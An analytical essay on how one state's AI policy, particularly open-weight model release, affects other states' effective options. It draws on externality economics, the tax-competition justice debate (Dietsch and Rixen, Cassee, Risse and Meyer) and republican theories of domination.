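# How One Country's AI Policy Affects the Options of Other Countries

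## What it means for one state's AI policy to narrow another's options

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mostly at home. Each decides what tests a company must run before it releases a model, whether the company may publish the model for anyone to download, and whether foreigners may use it. Models cross borders easily, so these decisions also affect people in other countries. Most states mainly use models developed elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of research written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. It reports that 64.5 per cent of the 2024 AI models that the research group Epoch AI classed as notable came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China.

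One state's AI policy almost certainly affects other states, but it is harder to say whether it takes choices away from them. This is because the policy can affect them in several ways, and a state can keep the legal power to do something long after doing it has stopped being useful.

### Direct effects and price effects

An externality is an effect, good or bad, that one party's choice has on others and that the chooser does not have to take into account. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives pollution as the standard bad example and research as a good one, since research adds to knowledge that people other than its funder can use.

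Hindriks and Myles, in a textbook chapter also titled *Externalities*, define the term more strictly. One agent's action must affect another's welfare "directly", which excludes effects that work through prices. An oil refinery imposes an externality in this sense if it pollutes a river and reduces the catch of a fishery downstream, but not if it only affects the fishery's profits by changing the price of oil. Economists call the price effect a pecuniary externality.

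AI policy has both kinds of effect. Suppose state A relaxes its rules. If criminals then use a model from A to break into a hospital's computers in state B, the effect on B is direct. If an AI firm moves from B to A because compliance is cheaper there, and engineers' pay in B falls, the effect comes through prices and competition.

The two-consumer model of Hindriks and Myles can be adapted to show why direct externalities are inefficient. Let z be how permissive A's policy is, u(z) the benefit to A and v(z) the effect on B, and let each unit of z cost A one unit. Acting alone, A chooses the z at which u′(z) = 1, but the two states' combined net benefit is greatest where u′(z) + v′(z) = 1. A's policy is therefore more permissive than the joint optimum if v′ is negative, and less permissive if v′ is positive. A's net benefit is flat at the level it chooses. If v′ is negative, A would lose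 almost nothing from a small reduction in z, while B's gain would be of a larger order, so both could benefit from a bargain. But according to Helbling, such bargains need well-defined property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. It is difficult to think of a pair of states that meets those conditions over AI.

Standard welfare economics treats price effects as less of a problem. Hindriks and Myles imagine students choosing between economics and law. Each new economist lowers the pay of all the others without taking this into account, but employers save exactly what the economists lose. The net effect is zero, so the right number of students still enter each profession. By the same reasoning, the lower pay of B's engineers is a saving for whoever hires them next.

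This result depends on markets being complete (people can trade everything they care about, including insurance against future events) and competitive (nobody is big enough to set prices). Where markets are incomplete, the welfare gains and losses from a price change need not cancel. Frontier AI seems to fit neither condition well, since it has a handful of suppliers and no obvious seller of insurance against losing a national industry. Efficiency also doesn't depend on who bears the loss, but B's government answers to B's residents, and a matching gain in A does little for them.

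Some competition does not work through prices. In the "rat race" that Hindriks and Myles describe, two students compete for rank, and extra effort reduces a student's payoff by c, which is less than ½. If neither makes the effort, each gets ½. If only one does, that student gets 1 − c and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets ½ − c. Each student does better by working harder, whatever the other does, so both work harder and end up worse off than if neither had, and no employer gains what they lose. A race between states for a military or technological lead seems closer to this than to the market for economists.

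Whether a policy wastes anything is a separate question from whether it narrows another state's options. A price effect that wastes nothing can still leave state B unable to adopt a policy, much as mobile capital limits what a state can tax.

### Weights, servers and what counts as an option

How far a policy's effects spread depends a good deal on how a company releases its model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (or "weights") of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor users and withdraw access. Bengio and colleagues describe different levels of access to hosted models: some customers get only a chat application, others can send requests through code, and others can adapt the model without holding the weights.

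Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. A provider can repair a hosted model for every user at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer an update and hope that people install it. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Licence terms do not help much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

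A formal option is a policy a state has the legal power to adopt. An effective option is a policy that would achieve its aim without too great a burden if the state adopted it. Foreign AI policy rarely removes formal options. The United States, for example, cannot repeal a Brazilian law. But foreign policy can make a state's own policy ineffective or too burdensome, and judging whether it has done so requires first stating what that policy was meant to achieve.

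The marginal contribution of a release is the difference it makes compared with what users could have done without it. If another model or route already gives users a comparable capability, the marginal contribution is close to zero, however dangerous the capability. Bengio and colleagues apply this idea to harm under the name "marginal risk" and warn that small increments add up. In an invented example, if ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some attack by 3 per cent, the risk ends up about 34 per cent higher, yet each of the ten developers can truthfully say that its own release changed little. B bears the total increase, but any complaint against A can only concern A's share.

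### Four channels

A country's AI policy can expose other states to harm by raising their risk of attacks, accidents or misuse. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that malicious actors could turn capabilities in chemistry, synthetic biology and hacking into weapons for use worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe a hacking case in *Sovereign by necessity?*. In September 2025, the American developer Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. The group had roughly thirty targets and broke into a small number of them. The model ran on hosted servers, so hosting evidently does not prevent misuse, though it does give the provider a chance to notice it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns observed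 so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so any state is responsible for part of its own exposure.

A foreign AI policy causes loss of enforcement when it makes it harder for another state, B, to apply its own rules. Ho and colleagues thought that cross-border access to AI products might make national regulation ineffective even inside the regulating state. Lancieri's *AI regulation* sets out the sequence. A government regulates what technology companies do on its territory. The companies either adapt their products or engage in regulatory arbitrage, shifting activity to places with looser rules. The government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. Every step involves a company, but once a model's weights are public, a user in B can get around B's rules without any company's help. Extending the rules abroad reaches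 only companies that still want something from B.

A foreign AI policy creates competitive pressure when it makes keeping strict rules more of an economic or military disadvantage. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) warned of a possible regulatory race to the bottom because states with less regulation might gain an edge. Its main example was autonomous weapons, and it did not claim that such a race had been observed. Bengio and colleagues say the trade-off between safety measures and domestic progress is sharper when a government believes that others are not taking comparable measures. If so, one state can put pressure on another by appearing lax, even if it is not.

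A restrictive AI policy can narrow another state's options by cutting off access to technology that state relies on. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users. They also report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

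A single decision by A can help B in one way and hurt it in another. If A forbids its companies to publish model weights, it may reduce B's exposure to harm but leave B more dependent on servers that A controls.

### Five policies and one release

Suppose a company in state A hosts a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. State B is worried about attacks on its hospitals and power grid. It can prohibit the capability, license its users, require providers to monitor use, delay access until defences are ready, or permit it freely. All five policies are more or less effective options if the company screens its customers everywhere and obeys B's rules inside B, and if no other model has this capability. The company then publishes the model's weights, which A's law allows.

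Formally nothing has changed. B's parliament can pass every law it could have passed the day before.

Free permission survives in the effective sense too, and has become easier, since B's firms no longer need an account with a foreign provider.

How much a ban can still achieve depends on its aim. A ban still works if B wants to keep its own banks and ministries from using the model, because such organisations mostly obey the law. It does very little to protect B's hospitals from attack, because attackers abroad were never subject to B's law and a determined resident can keep a copy on a private disk. It could even backfire by taking the model away from B's defenders while leaving it with the attackers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on such restrictions, argues more generally that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to less visible and less governable spaces.

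Licensing can still work for the largest models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few individuals own the hardware to run it. B can attach licence conditions to the data centres on its territory, but these would not cover smaller models or anyone who rents computers abroad.

A duty to monitor only works if there is a provider to carry it out. B can still impose one on companies that offer the published model as a service in B, because they are providers. China's rules work in roughly this way. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), they place duties on public-facing providers for content, labelling and incident handling, and exclude research and internal applications. Private copies have no provider, so the duty doesn't cover the people who run them, and these are the people B would most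 like to watch.

B entirely loses the option of waiting, which was meant to give hospitals time to repair their software before attackers had the tool. That works only if attackers have to wait too. B can still delay adoption at home, but this holds back only its own defenders. It can also spend more on repairs, which may shorten the period of danger but does not postpone its start. If A came to regret the release, it could not give B the lost time back.

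This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that no substitute exists. If a company in state C had published an equally capable model a month earlier, B would already have lost the option of waiting, and A would have added almost nothing to that loss. If C's company was going to publish a month later, A brought the loss forward by a month. B's options before the release were also less secure than a list of five policies suggests, since several of them worked only as long as a foreign company kept screening its customers and A's government let that company serve B.

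Despite these losses, B gains three options. It can run the model at home, where no foreign provider can switch it off and sensitive data can stay in the country. It can adapt the model, for instance to a minority language or to drafting legal documents, without paying to train a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues say costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Its own researchers can also inspect the model for flaws that the developer missed or did not disclose. The capability that frightened B is also useful for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which in July 2025 identified a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be repaired.

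The new options can also exist only on paper, because running a large model takes chips, electricity and skilled staff. Woodward and Rogoyski think small and middle powers could gain control over running models but could not train them at the leaders' pace. They also warn that Beijing could restrict future models, a risk for states that treat Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against American pressure. If that happened, B would keep the copy it has, but that copy would slowly go out of date.

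Whether B benefits overall therefore depends on its circumstances. A state with its own data centres and unreliable access to hosted models might welcome the release, while one with dependable access and old hospital software would probably have preferred the delay.

### How the question entered AI governance

Externalities appeared early in the literature on governing AI internationally. In May 2023, Tallberg and colleagues gave two reasons why AI had become a global matter, which were its externalities and the fact that the companies developing it operate in many jurisdictions. Two months later, Ho and colleagues proposed international bodies to manage "negative global externalities" and another to spread access to advanced systems.

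Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) used this idea to sort policy issues in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* They argued that because international cooperation is complex and costly, governments need grounds for choosing where to attempt it, and they named four: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. Applying these to nine policy areas, they found strong benefits from international governance in five: oversight of computing providers, content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The nine do not include a separate area for deciding whether to let companies publish weights.

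Bengio and colleagues repeat the four factors as challenges that are harder for countries to address without strong international coordination. They explain uneven capacity as differences in countries' ability to govern AI, and interoperability as the problem that incompatible national standards can fragment markets or weaken safety measures. Three of the four channels fit this scheme fairly easily. The scheme has no separate factor for loss of access, perhaps because it starts from problems that states would like to solve together, and a state that withholds a model may not consider the loss of access a problem.

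Coordination also has drawbacks, according to the 2026 report. It constrains national sovereignty and reduces regulatory experimentation, and it can lead to long negotiations among countries with different priorities and leave governments less free to fit rules to their own economies and institutions. A treaty that protected B's option to wait would therefore remove some formal options from both A and B.

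## Political theory: self-determination and the case of tax competition

A state that loses an option because of another state's AI policy has not necessarily been wronged. The other state acted lawfully, on its own territory and perhaps for good reasons. The fullest philosophical discussion of how such a choice could still be unjust is in work on tax competition. When one country cuts its tax on company profits, its neighbours keep their full legal power to tax, but investment may leave if they use it.

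### Legal and actual control over taxes

Dietsch and Rixen (2014), in *Tax Competition and Global Background Justice*, start from the purpose of taxation, which is to pay for public goods, broadly defined to include redistribution and the state itself. In their view, a self-governing state makes two basic fiscal choices: how large its public budget should be, and how to divide the benefits and burdens among its residents (how much to redistribute). It also chooses the means, such as the balance between income and consumption taxes.

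A state can have the legal right to make these choices (de jure sovereignty) without the ability to achieve what it wants with them (de facto sovereignty). This is the same distinction as the one between a formal and an effective option, and Dietsch and Rixen hold that self-determination requires de facto sovereignty. Cassee (2019), in *International tax competition and justice*, describes more exactly what a state loses. Under tax competition, a country can still redistribute or spend a large part of its income on public goods, but not without losing capital and shrinking its economy.

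Dietsch and Rixen assume that governments perfectly track their citizens' preferences, though they admit this is unrealistic. If a government cut taxes or relaxed its AI rules to please a few companies, it would be less clear whose self-determination other states were being asked to respect.

### Stable revenue, different taxpayers

Standard economic theory predicts that competition for capital will produce a race to the bottom, with low taxes on capital and too few public goods everywhere. Dietsch and Rixen concede that nothing so extreme has happened. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average corporate tax rate fell from 50 per cent in 1975 to 25.7 per cent in 2010, and the average top rate of personal income tax fell from 70 to 41.4 per cent. Yet corporate tax revenue stayed at about 2.5 per cent of GDP, and income tax revenue rose from 11.2 to 12.8 per cent.

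Their explanation is that governments cut rates but applied them to a broader base of income. This protected the budget, but highly profitable multinationals gained while small and medium-sized national firms paid more, and part of the burden moved from capital to labour and consumption. A low corporate rate also gives well-paid people a reason to take their income through a company, so governments often lowered the top personal rate to match. Rich countries therefore kept control of the size of their budgets by giving up some of the redistribution they wanted. Developing countries usually lacked the administrative resources to broaden their tax bases, and lost some control over both budget size and redistribution.

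Cassee explains the stable revenue differently, citing evidence that effective corporate tax rates did fall and that higher profits offset the loss. Under either explanation, someone who looked only at revenue would have missed the change.

The evidence is weaker on what caused the change. Some scholars think governments came to favour market-friendly taxation and would have cut rates without any competition. Dietsch and Rixen reply that competition drove the cuts to a significant extent, and they say most of the public finance literature supports this view. They accept that a country which cut its taxes for domestic reasons alone would have exercised its self-determination. Falling tax rates could result from either competition or domestic preferences, and so could looser AI rules.

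As with the stable revenue figure, a stable number can hide a loss of options when researchers measure the effects of AI policy. Suppose they count successful attacks on state B's hospitals before and after a company in state A publishes a powerful model, and find no change. The release may have made no difference, or B may have kept the number steady by spending money meant for wards on security. To find out whether B's options shrank, the researchers would also need to know what, if anything, B gave up to keep the number steady.

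### An injustice without a culprit

No single government forces another to cut its taxes. Dietsch and Rixen point out that the competitive pressure comes entirely from the competing governments' own acts, although none of them can remove it alone. They call the result a background injustice, meaning that the conditions under which states choose are unfair because no institution regulates them.

They take the idea from the philosopher Miriam Ronzoni, who developed it from John Rawls. Risse and Meyer (2016) reconstruct the reasoning in a review of Dietsch's book *Catching Capital*. A contract binds people only if they made it under fair conditions, for example without coercion. Over the years, many fair contracts can together create an imbalance of power that makes later contracts unfair. Since no particular contract is to blame, institutions have to keep the conditions fair. Ronzoni (2009),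 in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, extends this to dealings between states. On this view, whether states need a common institution depends on how they now interact, not on whether one already exists. Ronzoni's possible examples of interactions that require one are tax competition, escalating tariffs and company relocations.

An argument of this form suits AI in that it doesn't have to identify a guilty developer when many releases each add a little to the same risk. Its complaint is about background conditions, the rules under which all the developers acted. For the same reason, it gives B no claim to compensation from A, only grounds to demand that A join in making common rules.

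Risse and Meyer doubt that the argument carries over from citizens to states. The residents of one country live together under rules their state enforces by coercion, which helps explain why they owe one another fair conditions. It is less obvious why the people of Singapore should arrange their taxes so that Americans can have the budget they prefer. Risse and Meyer see no clear injustice if Singapore attracts capital from the United States. They would object if it drew capital from India or Indonesia, because people owe one another help in building basic institutions.

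In *Tax Competition and Global Interdependence* (2019), Risse and Meyer add that no state has an unqualified claim to its national income. International trade depends on states recognising one another's property rules, and Risse and Meyer argue that a state may recognise another's rules only if those rules are justifiable. A state therefore can't establish that it has been wronged merely by showing how much tax it would have collected without competition. Risse and Meyer report Dietsch and Rixen's reply that their theory covers only taxation and that its results are provisional until the rest of a theory of global justice is in place.

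The same question about the starting point arises for AI. If a model's release deprives B of time to repair its hospitals' software, B's complaint depends on its having had some claim to that time. B may have had that time only because no company had yet built such a model. Following Risse and Meyer, one would probably take the complaint more seriously from a poor state whose basic services were at risk than from a rich one that had put off its repairs.

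### From a test of motive to a two-part test

Dietsch and Rixen propose two principles. Their membership principle requires people and companies to pay tax where they are members, which means where they benefit from public services and infrastructure. They compare countries to two health clubs. If members of the cheap club can also get into the expensive one, they can use its equipment while its own members pay for it. A multinational does much the same when it produces goods in one country and records the profit in another.

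The principle forbids what the OECD calls "poaching", in which a state attracts savings or paper profits whose owners still live or produce elsewhere. It permits "luring", in which a company moves its operations. Enforcing the principle would probably make luring more common, because companies that could no longer shift profits on paper would have more reason to move factories.

To deal with luring, Dietsch and Rixen first proposed an "intentionality principle" in a draft of the article. Under this principle, a tax policy is legitimate if the country would adopt it even if it attracted no tax base from abroad, and illegitimate otherwise. When a country has mixed motives and would have cut its rate anyway, but by less, only the smaller cut is legitimate.

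In the published article, motive still matters but is no longer decisive on its own. Dietsch and Rixen imagine that Belgium builds specialised infrastructure to attract foreign firms. A test of motive alone would forbid this because the motive is strategic, even though other countries may respond by building their own infrastructure, and the resulting growth could leave all of them better able to pursue their fiscal aims.

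A test based only on effects would also forbid too much. Suppose the English want a smaller state than the Swedes and cut their corporate tax for that reason. Some Swedish capital moves to England. Sweden now has less room to pursue its own preferences, but forbidding the cut would deny England the self-determination the theory is meant to protect. Dietsch and Rixen therefore condemn a tax policy only if it is strategic and also reduces the total fiscal self-determination of states.

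| Motive | Does not reduce total self-determination | Reduces total self-determination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent of foreign capital | Legitimate: infrastructure built for domestic reasons that also benefits neighbours | Legitimate: the English tax cut |
| Strategic | Legitimate: Belgium's infrastructure | Illegitimate: Ireland's low corporate tax |

Ireland taxed corporate profits at between 10 and 12.5 per cent for decades and drew up to a quarter of American companies' direct investment in Europe. Many economic commentators consider this policy a success, so a negative verdict on it is controversial.

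Dietsch and Rixen want an International Tax Organization, modelled on the World Trade Organization (WTO), to hear complaints between states. It would judge policies partly by what had already happened, and would rely as far as possible on observable signs of motive, since governments can misstate their reasons. A tax break offered only to foreigners would be one such sign, because Dietsch and Rixen see no plausible purpose for it except to attract foreign capital.

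### Cassee's case for minimum rates

Cassee accepts something like the membership principle but rejects the two-part test. One objection concerns whose motive counts when members of a parliament vote for the same tax cut for different reasons. Some may think the rich already pay too much, while others may hope to attract investors.

Another problem is that the test favours states that moved early if it applies only to changes in tax law. Existing tax havens would keep their advantage and gain protection from new rivals. Applying the test to existing policies too would require working out what each country's taxes would be today if nobody had ever considered foreign capital.

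Cassee's main objection is that the test restrains states unequally. A noise rule would have the same flaw if it let people play music as loudly as they genuinely like but forbade them to turn it up just to drown out the neighbours. People who prefer quiet would have to put up with the noise and could not drown it out, while those who love loud music could do as they please. Similarly, a country that sincerely favours low taxes may cut them, but a country that cuts them to keep its capital can lose a case before the tax organisation, even if capital is still leaving.

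The inequality can grow over time. Once England has gained Swedish capital, a lower rate is enough to pay for the services it wants, so it can cut its rate again without any strategic motive. Sweden has less capital left to tax and must raise its rate, which drives out more capital. England's rate could eventually come close to the one it would have chosen had it competed for capital from the start. This argument assumes that a country's preferred tax rate falls as the capital in its economy grows, an assumption Cassee finds plausible.

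Cassee proposes that all states accept minimum tax rates on mobile tax bases, whatever their reasons for wanting lower ones. A minimum removes every state's legal option to set a lower rate, but it also makes higher rates more useful, because less capital leaves a country that adopts them. Up to a point, a state gains more actual control than it loses in legal control. That point differs between countries, so for some range of rates, a higher minimum would help some states at the expense of others.

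Cassee wrote that the chances of a global minimum tax rate were probably worse than slim. Governments have since planned a "two-pillar" reform of corporate taxation that includes a minimum rate. Love's *Profit shifting and tax competition policy* compares the reform with the minimum conditions for background justice.

### Three AI policies under the two-part test

Dietsch and Rixen wrote about taxes and did not defend applying their test to AI. Extending it to AI requires a counterpart to the two fiscal choices. A reasonable candidate is that a state should be able to decide how much risk from AI its residents bear and how they share the technology's benefits and burdens. The three policies that follow are invented.

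Suppose A stops requiring developers to have their models tested before release, because it wants laboratories to move there from B. A would have kept the rule if no laboratory had been likely to move, so its motive is strategic. Whether the policy is illegitimate then depends on its effects. B might drop its own tests to keep its laboratories, or it might keep the tests, lose the laboratories and find its residents using the untested models anyway. In both cases B has less control over risk, and A's policy would be illegitimate unless other states gained as much control as B lost. If the laboratories stay in B, near their engineers and customers, B loses little control and the policy is not illegitimate, despite its strategic motive.

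This is the case most like taxation, since a laboratory that moves takes jobs and tax payments with it. Exempting only newly arrived laboratories from testing would be equivalent to the tax break for foreigners, and A would struggle to give a domestic reason for it. If A attracted laboratories by building public computing centres, it would be acting more like Belgium. Whether governments have loosened AI rules under competitive pressure is a separate, empirical question.

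Now suppose A lets companies publish model weights because its own researchers need to inspect and modify them, and would do so even if nobody abroad downloaded a copy. The policy is then legitimate whatever it does to other states. If one of the models can find and exploit unknown software flaws, B may lose the option of waiting until its hospitals are ready, but this loss would not count against A.

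Cassee's comparison with noise seems to fit this case even better than it fits taxes, because B's hospitals face the same danger whatever A's motive was. Dietsch and Rixen could answer, as they do about England, that a state would have very little freedom if it had to avoid every side effect of its laws. That argument is a good defence of a tax cut but a weaker one of publishing a hacking tool, particularly if A could have given its researchers supervised access to the weights instead.

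The two-part test takes no account of such alternatives, but a rule closer to the WTO's might. Under WTO rules, as Dietsch and Rixen describe them, a government that restricts trade to protect consumers' health must produce scientific evidence of the danger. Cassee replies that this works only where a policy is a means to another end, and that a country may want low taxes simply because it thinks them just. But publishing weights for the sake of research is a means to an end. An outside panel could ask whether the research required publishing the weights, so on this point AI policy may be easier to judge than tax policy.

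In the last case, A pays its companies to publish models for free. It hopes that foreign firms will build products on these models and later need A's chips, updates and engineers. A would not pay if there were no foreign users, so its motive is strategic. The effects are harder to judge. A state without its own AI developers gains a model it can run and adapt, but a state with developers may lose them because they must compete with a free product. It may then have fewer alternatives if A changes its terms.

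In its first years this policy might well increase the total self-determination of states, which would make it legitimate for the same reason as Belgium's infrastructure. It could stop being legitimate a decade later if many firms found switching too expensive by then. Dietsch and Rixen prefer to judge policies after their effects appear, but by then the dependence would be hard to undo. Some philosophers would object to the dependence itself as a form of domination, even if A never took advantage of it.

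### Where the transfer to AI strains

Motives are likely to be at least as mixed in AI policy as in tax policy. A government might support open release for the sake of research, industry, national security and influence abroad. The draft's method for mixed motives works for tax rates because they come in degrees. If a country would have cut its rate from 30 to 25 per cent anyway but cut it to 20, the last five points are strategic. A single release can't be divided this way, since the weights are either public or not. If domestic research would have been reason enough to permit the release, it isn't strategic under this method, even if the government also hoped to make other countries dependent. A government could probably find a sufficient domestic reason for almost any release.

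Publishing a model also differs from attracting mobile capital because copying a model takes nothing away from the country it came from. Sweden has less capital when some of it moves to England, but A still has its model after someone in B downloads the weights. Neither country has poached anything, so the membership principle has little to apply to. Its nearest equivalent for hosted models might be a duty on providers to follow the rules of the countries whose residents they serve, but a published model may have no provider. If an international panel told a country to repeal a tax break, some of the capital might return. But A cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so the panel could only try to prevent the next release.

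A release also gives other states new options, which makes the two-part test harder to apply. The test allows gains in one place to offset losses in another, so it needs a way to add them up. Risse and Meyer observe that total self-determination can be measured in many ways and that choosing among them requires controversial assumptions about global justice. Cassee argues that a measure should reflect the value of a state's options as well as their number. A state that can no longer delay a dangerous capability but can now run a model at home, adapt it and inspect it has gained more options than it has lost. It may still be worse off by its own standards if it most wanted delay.

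Adding up options across states also ignores which states lose them. A release might increase the options of twenty states with data centres and reduce those of five without them, and the total could rise even if the five were the poorest. Cassee mentions other standards that would forbid this trade-off, such as guaranteeing every state a minimum of self-determination or giving priority to the state with the least.

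A common minimum of the kind Cassee recommends would also avoid the problem of motive in AI policy. For instance, states could agree that no company may publish a model above a certain level of capability until the model has passed certain tests and defenders have had a fixed period to prepare. The rule would apply to A whether it wanted research, laboratories or influence.

But such a rule would be more fragile than a minimum tax. If a tax haven refuses to join, it attracts only part of the world's capital, and the minimum still relieves some of the pressure on other states. A single state outside a publication rule could undo the delay for every other state at once if it had an equally capable model. The agreement would need to include nearly all the states whose companies can build such models, though few states have companies that can build the most capable ones.

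A rule on publication might also hurt poorer states by delaying their access to free models. Cassee concludes that a blanket exemption from minimum tax rates for low-income countries would set off a race to the bottom among them, so direct transfers of money would serve them better. An exemption from the publication rule would do little for most poor countries because they don't produce leading AI models. The nearest equivalent of a transfer would be subsidised access to hosted models, which would leave them relying on a provider that could withdraw it.

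## Political theory: harm, domination and the claim to a say

Under Dietsch and Rixen's test, state A may let a company publish a hacking model for the sake of A's own researchers, even if criminals then use it to shut down hospitals in state B. Most people would object that patients in B were harmed. B could also object that it now depends on a foreign company's goodwill, or that nobody in B had a say in the decision, and neither objection requires an injury. These three objections rest on different premises and can lead to opposite verdicts on the same policy.

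### Harm

According to the harm account, a state may not allow activity on its territory to set back the interests of people elsewhere. Most people accept the same rule for individuals. The rule assumes very little, since someone who denies any duty to help strangers can still accept a duty not to injure them. Rajczi's *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* examines the "Minimalist View", according to which people owe the foreign poor little or no positive help, and discusses Thomas Pogge's point that even this view may demand a good deal.

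A's policy harms people in B if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. As with marginal contribution, a release may therefore be harmless if a substitute already exists.

The person who breaks into B's hospital commits the crime, and A has only made it easier. That reduces A's responsibility but does not remove it. A pharmacist who leaves the poison cupboard unlocked bears some of the blame for a poisoning, though less than the poisoner. How much blame A bears would depend on whether it could foresee the misuse and whether it could easily have prevented it, for example by giving researchers supervised access.

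Benefits complicate the verdict too. Suppose the published model helps clinics in B catch ten cancers they would have missed, while an attack the model made possible kills two patients. The population of B is better off, but the two patients are not, and a rule against harming people protects each of them separately. B's government might accept such a trade on behalf of its residents, but it is less clear that A may make it for them.

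Suppose that the release ends B's option of waiting until its hospitals are ready, but no attack ever comes. If B paid for emergency repairs, the harm account can count that cost. If B did nothing and spent a year at higher risk, it is less obvious that B was harmed. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger has surely done wrong even if the stranger wakes up unhurt, so imposing a risk can be objectionable even when it causes no damage. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) summarises an argument about climate change in which Melissa Lane counts people as affected if emissions harm them or create a risk of harm.

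Suppose, finally, that B never meant to wait and was about to permit the tool anyway. B has lost an effective option, but it has suffered no damage, cost or unwanted risk, so it is hard to see any harm. If losing an option were harmful in itself, anyone who bought the last seat on a train would harm everyone else who might have wanted it. A lost option is therefore a reason to look for harm, but it is a harm only if something bad follows from it or if B had a claim to it.

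On this account, A acts wrongly if it permits a release that substantially increases the risk of serious injury abroad when it could have achieved its purpose more safely. Other releases are permissible even if they disrupt foreign governments' plans. The account is weak where risks accumulate, because many releases may each add too little risk to be condemned, even if together they add a lot.

### Domination

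The philosopher Philip Pettit addresses small contributions as part of a theory of freedom. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) draws on a republican tradition going back to ancient Rome, which holds that people are free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has a power of arbitrary interference in it. Someone has this power if they can intentionally remove an option, penalize it or misrepresent it without the chooser's permission or control. The power reduces freedom even if its holder never uses it. For example, people who live under a kind despot are unfree because the despot could stop being kind.

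Pettit applies this to states as well as individuals. A people is free only if its citizens control their own state and no foreign government, company or other body has arbitrary power over that state. The second condition follows from the first, because if outsiders can stop a state from adopting certain laws, its citizens don't fully control it, however fair their elections are. A treaty is different because the state has accepted the limits.

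Pettit's republican theory protects only "sovereign liberties", meaning choices that all peoples can exercise at the same time. These do not include one-sidedly adding to global problems such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. Both problems consist of many contributions that each do little damage, so the same limit could plausibly cover a series of risky model releases. Sovereign liberties also do not include oppressing one's own people. If B is a dictatorship and loses the option of censoring what its residents ask a model, republicans would not count this as a loss of freedom. Pettit objects to the domination of a state only because of what it means for the people the state represents.

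Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni develop the theory for a global economy in *What is a Free State?* (2016). They argue that globalisation creates unchecked forms of power through which other states and private bodies can dominate a state, and that its citizens are then exposed to domination themselves. In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (2024), Ronzoni explains that this is easy to miss because a multinational company that could move abroad often does not need to threaten to. Governments anticipate the move and weaken their labour protections in advance. An AI laboratory that could leave B for A may have similar power over B's regulator.

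This account can reach the opposite conclusion from the harm account. Suppose B's hospitals read scans with a hosted model from a company in A. The service is excellent and nobody has been hurt, so the harm account finds nothing wrong. But the company could end the service or change its terms, and A's government could order it to do so, as the American order of June 2026 showed. B's ministers might then hesitate to oppose A in trade talks. The company's record of only helping B is no defence, because Pettit's examples of how an outside body can dominate a state include a threat to withhold important assistance.

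If the company had published the model's weights instead, neither the company nor A could take them back. The release might harm B by leading to some attacks on it, while also making B freer in its dealings with A.

Hosting doesn't always involve domination. B has little to fear from a provider if it can easily switch to another, or if A has signed a treaty that B can enforce and that guarantees access and a notice period. Such a treaty would give B much of the independence it gains from a release, without anyone having to publish a dangerous model.

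Open release can also create new dominators. Pettit mentions networks that threaten a people with terror unless it meets their demands. A criminal gang that could shut down B's hospitals whenever it liked would have much the same power. Publishing a hacking model might therefore free B from domination by one large company but expose it to domination by several small gangs. On the republican view, releasing a model that reads scans or translates documents is clearly good, but releasing the hacking model could be good or bad.

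The option of waiting is awkward for republican theory. Before the release, the company could end B's option at any time, so it arguably dominated B. Afterwards the company no longer has that power, but only because the option is gone, and it would be strange to say that the release freed B. Pettit's requirement that everyone must be able to enjoy a liberty at the same time suggests a solution. It rules out a right for every state to hold back a capability until that state is ready, since the slowest state could then stop publication everywhere, but it would allow a fixed waiting period of the same length for all states.

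A more general difficulty is that Pettit defines domination as something that exists only between agents. After a release, B may be unable to enforce its rules on private users even though nobody has gained power over B. Pettit also recognises "structural domination", in which people live under structures that make it easier for others to dominate them, but this still requires an agent who dominates. Ronzoni's concern with states that have lost control of their most important decisions seems to fit B's position better, but it makes domination harder to distinguish from mere weakness.

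### Dependence on the next release

A critic might reply that open release does not really give up power. A company that can't recall its last model can still decline to publish the next one, and A can forbid it to publish. B's copy will become outdated, so B will have to stay on good terms with both the company and A.

The reply is partly right, but a publisher's power is weaker than a host's. B may be left without a model overnight if a host withdraws its service, but if a publisher stops releasing new models, B keeps a working one and has time to look for another. How much that time is worth depends on what B uses the model for. A year-old model can still read scans, but one that defends computer networks may be of little help once attackers have a better one. If several companies in different countries publish comparable models, one company's threat to stop publishing carries little weight.

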